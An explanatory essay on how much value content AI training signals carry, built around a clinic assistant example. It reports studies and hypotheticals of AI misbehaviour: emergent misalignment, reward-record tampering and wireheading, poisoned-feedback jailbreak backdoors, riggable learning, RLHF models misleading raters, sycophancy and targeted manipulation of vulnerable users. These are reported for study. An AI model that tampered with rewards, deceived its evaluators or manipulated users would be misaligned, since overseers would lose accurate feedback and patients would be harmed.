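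*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that GPT-4's parameters hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, nearly 100 million times as many as the mathematics run could provide. Much of that capacity may be unused or redundant, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the add-on much further, to 13 numbers of 16 bits each. That is 208 bits in total, less than the clinic's one-line rule. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 91% on a test of school mathematics, up from 76% before training. The size of this gain is uncertain, because a table in the same paper, using figures from other researchers, gives the model 88.2% before this training. The average across six mathematics tests is more convincing. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1%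 with 13 parameters, and to 55.2% when training could change all 7.6 billion.

The training signal was larger than 208 bits. The model attempted each of 7,500 school problems four times in each of three passes, which gives 90,000 right-or-wrong verdicts. The 13 numbers could hold at most 208 bits of that information, so the final adjustment contained less than a four-hundredth of what the verdicts could have conveyed.

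Training the same 13 parameters to copy worked solutions raised the model's score only to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that copying wastes capacity because the model must reproduce every detail of a solution, including its wording, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is right. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay, similarly argues that reinforcement learning provides few bits, but that they are precisely targeted to the task.

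The essay adds that this works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. If it solves a problem half the time, each verdict provides 1 bit. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a verdict provides about 0.011 bits on average, and if it never succeeds, a verdict provides 0 bits. Similarly, the nurse can't select a kind of reply that the assistant never writes.

In a similar experiment by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the adapted model's skill came mostly from pretraining, rather than from a method in the adjustment that would work in any network. They looked for short programs that adapt a model to a task, and found one of only 4,358 bits that raised a 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2% on school mathematics. None of the pretrained models they tested scored above 29.6% without help. When they started instead from a 7-billion-parameter network with random parameters, the best program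 they found reached only 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version of the same network.

All of this concerns tasks whose answers a program can check. The values in the nurse's verdicts may be harder to select than the ability to do sums. Morris and colleagues suggest that their training might mainly teach the model to write longer solutions, which helps in mathematics but wouldn't make a reply kinder. Their model may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, since models from another family, Llama, needed about ten times as many adjusted parameters to reach the same performance.

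### Emergent misalignment

Training that makes models worse gives better evidence about values. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write insecure code. The model then misbehaved in ways unrelated to programming, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

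Nadaf (2026) explains in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the training set had 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. When the prompts said that the code was for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared, although the code was nearly identical.

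If training selects among patterns the model has already learned, that would explain this. In human writing, someone who secretly gives people unsafe code is probably malicious in other ways too, while someone who writes the same code for a course is probably a teacher. But the breadth of the change might also be a side effect of training, if the adjustments that help a model write insecure code happen to change unrelated behaviour.

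Nadaf tried to distinguish these explanations by looking for the bad pattern before any bad training. He had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Any difference in the model's internal activity therefore came from the description. These differences were similar across four unrelated subjects.

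He then trained the model on harmful data while removing that shared part of its activity. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random part of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared part to the original model, without any harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the narrow training used something already in the model.

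Nadaf's result is weaker evidence that the pattern came from human text, because his model had already been trained to follow instructions. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the 0% may partly reflect a failure to learn. The model also didn't reproduce the original contrast in his tests with insecure code, where the course version produced misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for the ordinary version.

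*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested the role of pretraining more directly in an artificial world where each task has an aligned and a misaligned version. The researchers varied the share of pretraining data from the misaligned versions, then trained every model on aligned behaviour, and finally on misaligned behaviour in one narrow task. For a hard task, more misaligned pretraining data made the misaligned behaviour spread further. The ratio of its spread to its strength on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. For an easy task, the share made little difference, so pretraining probably isn't the whole explanation.

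A model can learn to behave badly in just one subject. In the research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, researchers penalised a model for changing its behaviour elsewhere, and it learned to give bad medical advice while answering other questions normally. The later paper *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution. This fits a description-length argument, since if a model already has a general pattern for harmful answers, "give harmful answers" takes fewer bits to specify than "give harmful answers about medicine and nothing else". Experts surveyed before the original emergent misalignment results came out had not predicted them.

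The danger also seems to depend on how long training lasts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which evaluates more than a million responses, finds that broad misalignment appears late, after the model has learned the coding task, and that stopping early avoids it. So even if the pretrained model already had the pattern, the first examples may not be enough to select it.

The measurements are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate shifted substantially when researchers scored the same answers with different judges or thresholds. It also reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things. If selection is the right explanation, models have learned several bad patterns, and the training data affects which one appears.

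A clinic manager could cause this without meaning any harm. Suppose the manager wants to save money on appointments and trains the assistant on a few thousand replies that put off patients whose complaints are expensive to treat. The assistant may learn to write as someone who doesn't care about patients, including when they ask about an overdose.

### Labels that a model writes

The constitutional method can replace the nurse altogether. The clinic's managers publish a two-page guide to good replies. A model reads the guide and two drafts, then chooses the draft that fits the guide better. It does this for 50,000 pairs overnight, and the assistant then trains on these choices.

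The labels contain no more information about what the managers want than the guide and the selection of messages did, because processing can't create information. But to follow the guide's instruction to "reassure patients where appropriate", the model has to decide what is appropriate in thousands of cases, most of which the managers may never have thought about. Those decisions depend on the text it learned from and on any feedback it received from its own developers.

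The clinic can estimate how much the model contributes by having a second model label the same pairs with the same guide. If the two disagree on 8,000 of the 50,000 pairs, at least 16% of the labels depend on which model the clinic used. Agreement on the rest doesn't show that the guide determined those labels, because both models may have learned the same assumptions from similar text. To check whether it did, the clinic would have to change the guide and see which labels change.

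A longer guide leaves less for the model to fill in. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec both describe at length how a model should behave. Anthropic's document explains the reasons for much of its guidance and relies mostly on the model's judgement, with a few fixed prohibitions. The Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them, with OpenAI's own rules above those of developers and users, and includes worked examples. A 20,000-word document has about 120,000 characters, so it would take about 120,000 bits even with very good compression, at about 1 bit per character.

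A specification of that length contains a lot of value content. It can separate patterns that short signals leave mixed together. For instance, an instruction not to add warnings just to avoid blame favours the clinician over the lawyer. But the specification still uses value-laden words such as "harm" and "helpful", which the model interprets using what it learned from other people's writing.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values. They warn that replacing human raters with models may remove ways for people to contest the values a system learns. At the clinic, a nurse who dislikes a kind of draft can reject it. Once a model writes the labels, she has to persuade the managers to change the guide, and the model may not interpret the new wording as she meant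 it.

Reading a dataset may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model on insecure code until it became misaligned, then had it write sequences of numbers. They deleted sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned.

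### Knowing values and pursuing them

If a model can judge tens of thousands of drafts sensibly from two pages of guidance, specifying values may be easier than the complexity of value thesis suggests. Matthew Barnett made this argument about GPT-4 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed much of the thesis, thinks Barnett misses its point.

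Barnett is interested in the problem of producing a function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is. This problem falls between getting a machine to understand human values and getting it to care about them. A machine that merely understands values might lie or stay silent when someone asks it about an outcome. GPT-4 answers, and Barnett thinks it distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person does. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expected a very intelligent machine to misunderstand those values.

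He argues that MIRI's researchers had treated this as a hard problem in its own right. An Arbital page, for example, said that a rule for learning values is probably much shorter than the values themselves, but that by 2017 every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed. With a model that can judge outcomes, designers only have to make an AI care about the output of one particular function, rather than a vast and vaguely defined set of human wishes. On this view, the complexity of value shows that machines must learn values instead of having programmers write them out, but it shows little about whether alignment is hard.

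Barnett rejects the objection that an average person's judgement isn't good enough to guide a very powerful machine. He considers that standard unreasonable and says MIRI didn't set it in its earlier writing. In Yudkowsky's own example, you wish for your mother to be out of a burning building, and a magical device grants the wish by throwing her out of it. GPT-4 can easily identify this as an outcome you didn't want.

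Yudkowsky replies that his argument was always about the complexity of the goal that has to end up inside an AI. A perfect judge outside the AI doesn't make that goal simpler. Such a judge might help with some approaches to alignment, but he thinks those would still fail, because nobody knows how to make an AI aim at any chosen thing, simple or complex.

He also denies that designers can just connect the function to an AI. The judge has to exist physically, perhaps as a person with a button, and an AI that experiments to learn what gets the button pressed will discover that drugging the person also works. The AI may understand exactly what the person meant and still try to get the button pressed.

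Barnett answers that checking work is usually easier than doing it, and that people can monitor an AI and evaluate its output using tools that have no goals of their own. He therefore expects supervisors to stay in control and give accurate rewards. He also thinks a general argument that it is hard to make AI care about anything doesn't answer his narrower claim about specification.

Barnett has the better case on that narrower claim. Given a pretrained model, a question such as "Which of these replies is better for the patient?" is a short program that produces sensible verdicts on a huge range of messages, without anyone having to write them out by hand. Few people in 2007 would have expected so short a question to work. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, which strengthens his argument.

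But the ability to judge a reply doesn't determine which goal the assistant will learn in training. Suppose the clinic uses a model as the judge and trains the assistant on its scores. An assistant that aims at good care and one that aims at high scores will write the same drafts whenever the judge is right. More scores from those cases can't distinguish the two, just as labels about tablets couldn't distinguish the clinician from the lawyer. The assistants behave differently only when the judge is wrong, and then the one that aims at high scores has a reason to hide the mistake.

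Emergent misalignment also shows how easily a model's conduct can change without much change in its knowledge. Training on a few thousand examples of insecure code probably doesn't erase a model's knowledge that slavery is wrong. If the clinic asked such a model to grade someone else's drafts, it might still be able to identify which draft was safe for the dizzy patient, but it wouldn't necessarily grade honestly or write a safe reply itself.

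## How the human signal gets corrupted

Even if the assistant interprets every verdict correctly, the verdict itself may be bad. The nurse makes a judgement and presses a key, and a database records the key press. The verdict can go wrong at each of these steps.

The clinic's rule is to send a draft only if the nurse approves it, but the software can only check whether the database contains an approval.

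| What goes wrong | Example | Did the nurse approve the draft? | Does the database say so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse lacks information | A fluent draft leaves out a drug interaction | Yes | Yes |
| The nurse has changed | After months of curt drafts, she no longer minds them | Yes | Yes |
| Someone forges the signal | A colleague approves drafts under her name | No | Yes |
| Something alters the record | The assistant changes "rejected" to "approved" | No | Yes |

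The software sends the draft in all four cases. If the nurse lacked information or has changed, even someone who reads the rule in plain English would agree that the clinic followed it. The assistant now receives different value content through the same wording.

### Learning from rewards that may be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe all such failures with one model. Each situation *s* has a true reward and an observed reward, and a corruption function *C* links them:

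observed reward in *s* = *C*ₛ(true reward in *s*)

If *C*ₛ leaves the true reward unchanged, the signal in that situation is accurate. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so *C* turns any true reward there into the maximum. In another, a real experiment with a boat-racing game, the trained agent kept circling a small lagoon to hit the same targets, which gave it a high score while it lost every race. Random errors in a reward average out over many trials, but the reward in the lagoon is too high every time.

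Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can cope with corruption if nothing limits what form it takes. Armstrong and Mindermann's warning about very large losses rests on this theorem. Suppose the database shows that the nurse approves every warm draft and rejects every curt one. The database may be right, or she may have the opposite taste and the software may record each verdict the wrong way round. The assistant sees identical entries in either case. If it writes 100 drafts and *w* of them are warm, then *w* are good in the first case and 100 − *w* are good in the second, so in at least one case no more than 50 are good. The worst possible assistant would get all 100 wrong, so every assistant risks at least half the largest possible loss.

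Knowing that corruption is rare helps little. Suppose there are ten kinds of draft, worth 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of the recorded values are wrong. The kind with the highest recorded value may really be worth 0.1, while the kind with the lowest is worth 1. An assistant that always picks the kind with the highest recorded value then loses 0.9 on every draft compared with the best choice. An assistant that treats the records only as evidence about the true values can do just as badly, because it can't tell which records are wrong.

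Extra sources of feedback can solve this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a situation only while it is in that situation, so no other report can contradict a corrupt one, such as the one from the shower. In what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning, the agent can also learn about one situation from another. It might watch an expert choose between situations, read stories about them, or receive an occasional careful evaluation from a person. If at most *q* situations give corrupt reports, the agent can learn the true reward of any situation that it can observe either from a situation known to be sound or from more than 2*q* situations. With one corrupt source, three sources are enough, because the two sound ones agree and form a majority.

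Suppose a fault in the clinic's evening software records every draft as excellent. Nobody will notice if that software is the only source of scores for evening drafts. If the nurse also scores them at her desk the next morning, and a pharmacist scores them from the pharmacy, the two correct scores outnumber the faulty one.

This works when the corruption depends on where someone makes the judgement, but not when it depends on the draft, because a draft that misleads the nurse in the evening may mislead the pharmacist too. Everitt and colleagues say that faulty evaluations by people probably need different assumptions. If every source is wrong in the same way, no agent can tell this from a world where every source is right.

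A cruder protection is to optimise less. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *f* of a set of ordinary actions that people trust. If the scores of those actions are wrong by *c* on average, the quantilizer overestimates its choice by at most *c*/*f* on average. Suppose the nurse's ratings of ordinary drafts, on a scale from 0 to 10, are wrong by 0.1 on average. An assistant that picks from the best tenth overestimates by at most 1 point on average. For the best hundredth, the limit is 10 points, the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing. The clinic also has to find the trusted set and estimate *c* without knowing which ratings are corrupt.

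### Altering the record

A machine whose goal is to have a reward button pressed may seize the button. Demski and Garrabrant ask what happens if designers instead build the evaluator into the machine, as a sealed box that observes events and issues rewards. The box could be intelligent and even punish attempts to modify it. But an agent whose goal is a high output from the box will still have an incentive to take control of it once the agent understands the situation.

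The solution they favour, which they credit to Daniel Dewey, is to change what the agent does with the box. The agent predicts what each plan would lead to and puts that prediction through the box as it is now. Suppose the clinic's assistant compares two plans:

| Plan | What the box would output afterwards | How the present box scores the predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write careful replies | 8 | 8 |
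| Rewrite the box so that it always outputs 10 | 10 | 0 |

An assistant that maximises the box's future output rewrites the box. One that uses the present box to evaluate plans writes careful replies, because the present box gives a score of 0 to rewriting the box and neglecting patients. Demski and Garrabrant remark that the first kind of agent keeps working against each defence people try, whereas the problem disappears with the second kind.

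*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this for an agent that can rewrite its own goal at any time. For example, a chess program discovers a fault in its text interface that lets it replace its goal with one that always gives full marks. The ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current goal. If the chess program instead judges the future by the goal it would have after the change, it has every reason to make the change. If it ignores the effects of modification, it sees no reason to avoid the change and may make it by accident.

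Once the assistant has altered the record, the clinic can replace the nurse with anyone and the scores will stay the same, so by the substitution test she now contributes nothing. The altered record still satisfies the specification "maximise recorded approvals".

Consulting the present evaluator also has limits. The box has to judge what happens to patients, since a box that only reads the database would give the altered entries full marks. It also needs a standard for good outcomes. If that standard is whatever people want, the assistant can change what people want instead of tampering with the box. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want only more of the drug, so they become very easy to satisfy. They call for "stable pointers", which refer to someone's values without giving the machine a reason to tamper with wherever those values are stored.

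### Forged approvals and poisoned labels

Ordinary computer security deals with much of the forgery problem. The clinic can require the nurse to sign each verdict with a key that only she holds, and keep a log that the assistant has no permission to edit. The signature shows that the verdict came from her, but she could have signed it without reading the draft.

Dishonest raters are harder to exclude because they submit their labels through the proper channel. If the specification says to follow the preferences of the people the clinic hired, a hired rater who lies does not violate it.

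*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a rater who wants a chatbot to give harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appears. False labels on 0.5% of the data reduced a reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers when the phrase was present from 75% to 44%. The chatbot itself was harder to corrupt, since about 5% of the labels had to be false for the behaviour to survive the whole training process.

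A few lies can do this because they all concern the same rare phrase. Few honest labels involve that phrase, so little counteracts the false ones, and a test on ordinary messages won't reveal the problem. The clinic could have three people label every pair and take the majority, which would defeat one liar at three times the cost, but not two who coordinate their answers. Checking a sample by hand is cheaper, but if 50 of 10,000 labels are false, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about 78% of the time.

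### Choosing what to learn

An assistant that leaves the nurse, her keys and the database alone may still influence what it learns by choosing whom to ask and when.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates this with an agent that is unsure whether it should make cakes or cause deaths. It gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right before it acts. Suppose it judges everything by its present, divided values, so that a cake and a death are each worth 0.5:

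Asking: 0.5 × (1 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (3 × 0.5) = 1

Not asking: 3 × 0.5 = 1.5

If the agent asks, half the time it will learn that cake is right and bake one cake, which is worth only 0.5 by its present values. So it causes three deaths without asking. This is a danger of judging the future by present values when those values are still incomplete.

The remedy is to score each possible future by what the agent would have learned in it. A cake then counts in full if the programmers say that cake is right. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, more than the 1.5 from causing three deaths without asking, so the agent asks. But suppose it can already predict that the programmers will say "cake". Asking will lead to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay split between cake and death, so three deaths are still worth 1.5, and it prefers not to ask. If cakes were the easier option, it would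 be just as eager to ask.

Armstrong's requirement for avoiding this resembles a rule about ordinary evidence. If you know that tomorrow's newspaper will convince you that it rained in Lisbon, you should believe it today. Likewise, an agent that knows it will be told "cake" should already value cakes. More exactly, given any fact the agent might learn, none of its actions should change the probability it expects to give to any set of values.

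Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process riggable if the agent can push it in a chosen direction. In their example, a child decides on a career by asking a parent. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and being a doctor gives a reward of 1 if medicine is. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child asks the mother. The child does so even if asking her reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. The child then accepts a loss by the standards of both careers to end up with the standard that is easier to satisfy.

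In a version set in a small simulated world, the agent does the opposite and avoids asking. Both parents would say "doctor", and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Without asking, the agent still gives each career a probability of 0.5, so it goes straight for the banker's money and calculates its reward as 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Its true reward is −0.1. If it had acted on the answer it knew it would get, it would have earned 0.9.

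Suppose the assistant at the clinic can choose which nurse reviews a draft, and it learns that the tolerant nurse approves blunt drafts, which are quicker to write. It then sends her every blunt draft. A nurse has still approved everything that goes out, and no one has lied, but the data no longer includes the strict nurse's opinion.

Keeping the odds even isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that tosses a coin before the game. On heads it plays white and earns its reward if white wins, and on tails it plays black and earns its reward if black wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards, but not the colours. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, but after the swap it always earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

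They propose making the agent learn about something it can't affect. An agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to what would have been in the envelope if nobody had turned the agent on, it learns nothing useful by writing its own message. In the clinic, the instruction would refer to what the nurse on a rota fixed in advance would have said.

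This works in their experiments, but somebody has to choose the imagined conditions. In the career example, the experimenters picked a default in which the child asks the mother, so her answer counts as correct. If they had picked the father, the same child would have had to become a doctor. Similarly, how much the strict nurse counts depends on the rota. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want this protection have to settle a great deal in advance. They then lose part of the advantage of pointing to a person, which was that she could handle cases they had not foreseen.

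### Mistakes the nurse cannot see

An honest nurse with a secure key can still approve a bad draft because she can't tell that it is bad. Training on her approval then favours flaws she doesn't notice.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train language models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems. People then had between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. The training made the answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and by 18 for the programs, although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The models are old now, but the same thing can happen whenever a rater makes mistakes and training rewards the wrong answers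 the rater accepts.

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, can win approval in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The users' ratings were probably sincere, since people often like agreement, so OpenAI had a fairly accurate measure of something it didn't want to maximise.

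*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers made people more certain they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants still rated these answers as better and trusted the model more. Training a model on those ratings would make it more sycophantic.

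People may miss mistakes partly because they have so much text to judge. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems tried to change people's opinions on British policy issues. The systems averaged 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The total number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

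When the researchers limited an AI to messages of about 55 words at human typing speed, the number of claims fell to about 12 and the AI did no better than coached elite debaters. This suggests a simple safeguard for the clinic, which could limit how much the assistant may write in defence of a draft. But those debaters still moved opinion by 9.7 points, so short messages can still persuade. A short explanation may also leave out the fact the nurse needs.

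The obvious remedies are more time and better information, and the clinic can also delay some verdicts until it knows what happened to the patient. Better information helps with facts that somebody can look up, but less with questions such as whether a reply was reassuring enough. A patient's outcome may take months to appear or depend on much besides the reply.

### People whose preferences change

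A machine that learns from people may also change what they want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that most alignment methods assume people's preferences don't change, and ask which version of a person a system should serve if they do.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He doesn't want to see any and rates the first one at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. After three showings the total is +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two steps to work with. Bob ends up sincerely satisfied, and the system has followed the specification "maximise Bob's ratings" as written.

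Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in every one. Six of them differ mainly in whose judgement they use:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at the start | The system holds him to old preferences, even if he has good reasons to change |
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making him easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if he approves of it afterwards |
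| The person he would have become without the system | The system can't help him improve on that |
| One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version he might become, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

A system that serves a person's initial preferences can still change him, even though it gains nothing by changing what he will want later. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

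Standard training with human feedback is closest to serving the person as they are at the end of the interaction. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so their judgement reflects any influence it has had on them through flattery, an air of authority or missing information.

Designers can also limit how far ahead a system plans. A system that considers only the next step can't carry out a slow campaign to change someone. But some bad influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets clicks even though it erodes readers' trust over time, and a system that planned further ahead would take that loss into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

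The mathematics can't show whether a change was for the worse. Suppose the nurse dislikes drafts that admit uncertainty. The assistant keeps writing them, and she comes to prefer them after seeing that patients cope well. Her ratings could follow exactly the same pattern as Bob's, yet most people would say she had learned something. To tell the cases apart, the clinic needs a view about which kinds of influence are legitimate, and a rule that only names the nurse doesn't contain one. Carroll and colleagues doubt there is a general solution, but they note that people help one another acceptably without one.

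A system can also learn to influence only some people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. When 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. If 2% of the clinic's patients were affected, a manager who read one conversation from each of 50 randomly chosen patients would have a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

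### How far AI systems can move people

In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well AI systems persuade. On policy questions, the AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further on a scale from 0 to 100 than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) similarly found that leading models persuade better than standard campaign advertisements.

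In all of these experiments, people had agreed to take part in a study and the AI argued openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified version, and at the end some of that group had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

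Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

The two studies agree better than these headlines suggest. The open conversation in the second study moved people 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5, about 12% of the scale's length. Hackenburg and colleagues found an immediate effect of about 13 points out of 100 among the people they later contacted again. So an open conversation with an AI seems to be quite persuasive in both studies, and the covert campaign was weak mainly because it seldom took place. Although changes to the chatbot encouraged talk about economics, 40% of the people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. If the campaign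 had no effect on them, its effect on the rest was about 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

Timing may explain some of the remaining gap, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

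This is reassuring about chatbots that try to change their users' politics in passing, but less so about people who rate a machine's work. Basic income rarely comes up in conversation, whereas the nurse reads the assistant's drafts all day, and each one implies a view of how patients should be treated. Even though nobody has told the assistant to persuade her, training that rewards approval could favour drafts and explanations that gradually change what she approves of. Because she sees new ones every day, the effect would have less time to fade. Neither study measured this, so how much it would change her views is unknown.

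To measure how much the assistant changes nurses' standards, the clinic could copy the design that Velez and colleagues used. It would keep a few nurses away from the assistant and, every three months, ask both groups to judge the same 100 drafts. If the groups agreed at the start, and a year later the nurses who use the assistant approve 70 of the drafts while the others approve 45, the assistant has probably changed their standards. The clinic would then have to find out why, because the 25 extra approvals would look the same whether the nurses had learned from experience that patients prefer shorter replies or had just got used to them.

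## Claims that a specification contains no values

The clinic's rule, "send a draft only if the nurse approves it", doesn't mention health, kindness or honesty, so someone might call it value-free. That could mean that the rule contains no values, that its designers made no value choices, or that it is neutral between people with different values. The clinic could accept the first claim and still reject the other two.

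The formula contains almost no values. "Approves" refers to a key press, and the wording stays the same whether the nurse likes or hates blunt drafts.

Its designers still chose the nurse and decided what happens when nobody gives a verdict. Suppose forty drafts are waiting when the nurse goes home. Under the clinic's rule, none goes out until morning. If the designers had written "send a draft unless the nurse rejects it", all forty would go out unread. Neither rule mentions values, but choosing between them requires weighing a late reply against an unchecked one.

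The rule is neutral between nurses, because whoever is on duty gets her way, but it favors nurses over patients. A patient who wants to hear the facts bluntly will get gentle replies whenever the strict nurse is working, because the rule gives his preference no weight.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept and assist correction or shutdown by its operators. In *0. CAST*, Harms (2024), who works at MIRI, argues that designers should make corrigibility the only thing an AI pursues, a plan he calls Corrigibility as Singular Target. He explained the plan in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in October 2025. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, wrote in his summary that Harms wants to give AIs "no values at all".

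Harms's plan responds to a problem that Soares and colleagues had with their stop button. Their agent also had a task, and it kept having reasons to interfere with the button because of that task. Harms removes the task, so the agent's only goal is to stay correctable. It has no other goal to protect, and it does useful work only because the people in charge ask for it.

Harms remarks in the same interview that AI researchers use "goals", "values" and "preferences" to mean much the same thing. By that usage a corrigible AI has one value, so "no values at all" can't be literally true. His own description is more careful. He wants a machine that is "not trying to do the moral calculus" and leaves it to people to make good wishes. This describes what the machine pursues, but not how much it has to know about people's values or who decides whose wishes count.

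A corrigible AI has to know quite a lot, because Harms wants it to do more than obey. In his example, someone orders an AI to shut down so that she can modify it, without knowing that a spy is in the server room. An obedient AI would just shut down, but a corrigible one would warn her about the spy first. Similarly, if a nurse switched off a clinic's assistant with forty messages unanswered, a corrigible assistant would first tell her about the one that mentions chest pain, so it has to know which of the forty she would want to hear about. Harms also wants the AI to check with people before high-stakes actions and to get on with low-stakes ones, and "high-stakes" is a value-laden term.

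A pretrained model has probably already learned that chest pain matters more than a question about parking. The designers can then leave that judgment out of the formula, but it still comes from the people who wrote the training text. Whoever supplies the training examples adds more value content, because they have to judge which answers are deferential. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) suggests several ways to train a corrigible AI, including human feedback on how well it defers to people and empowers them, and a constitution that covers only corrigibility.

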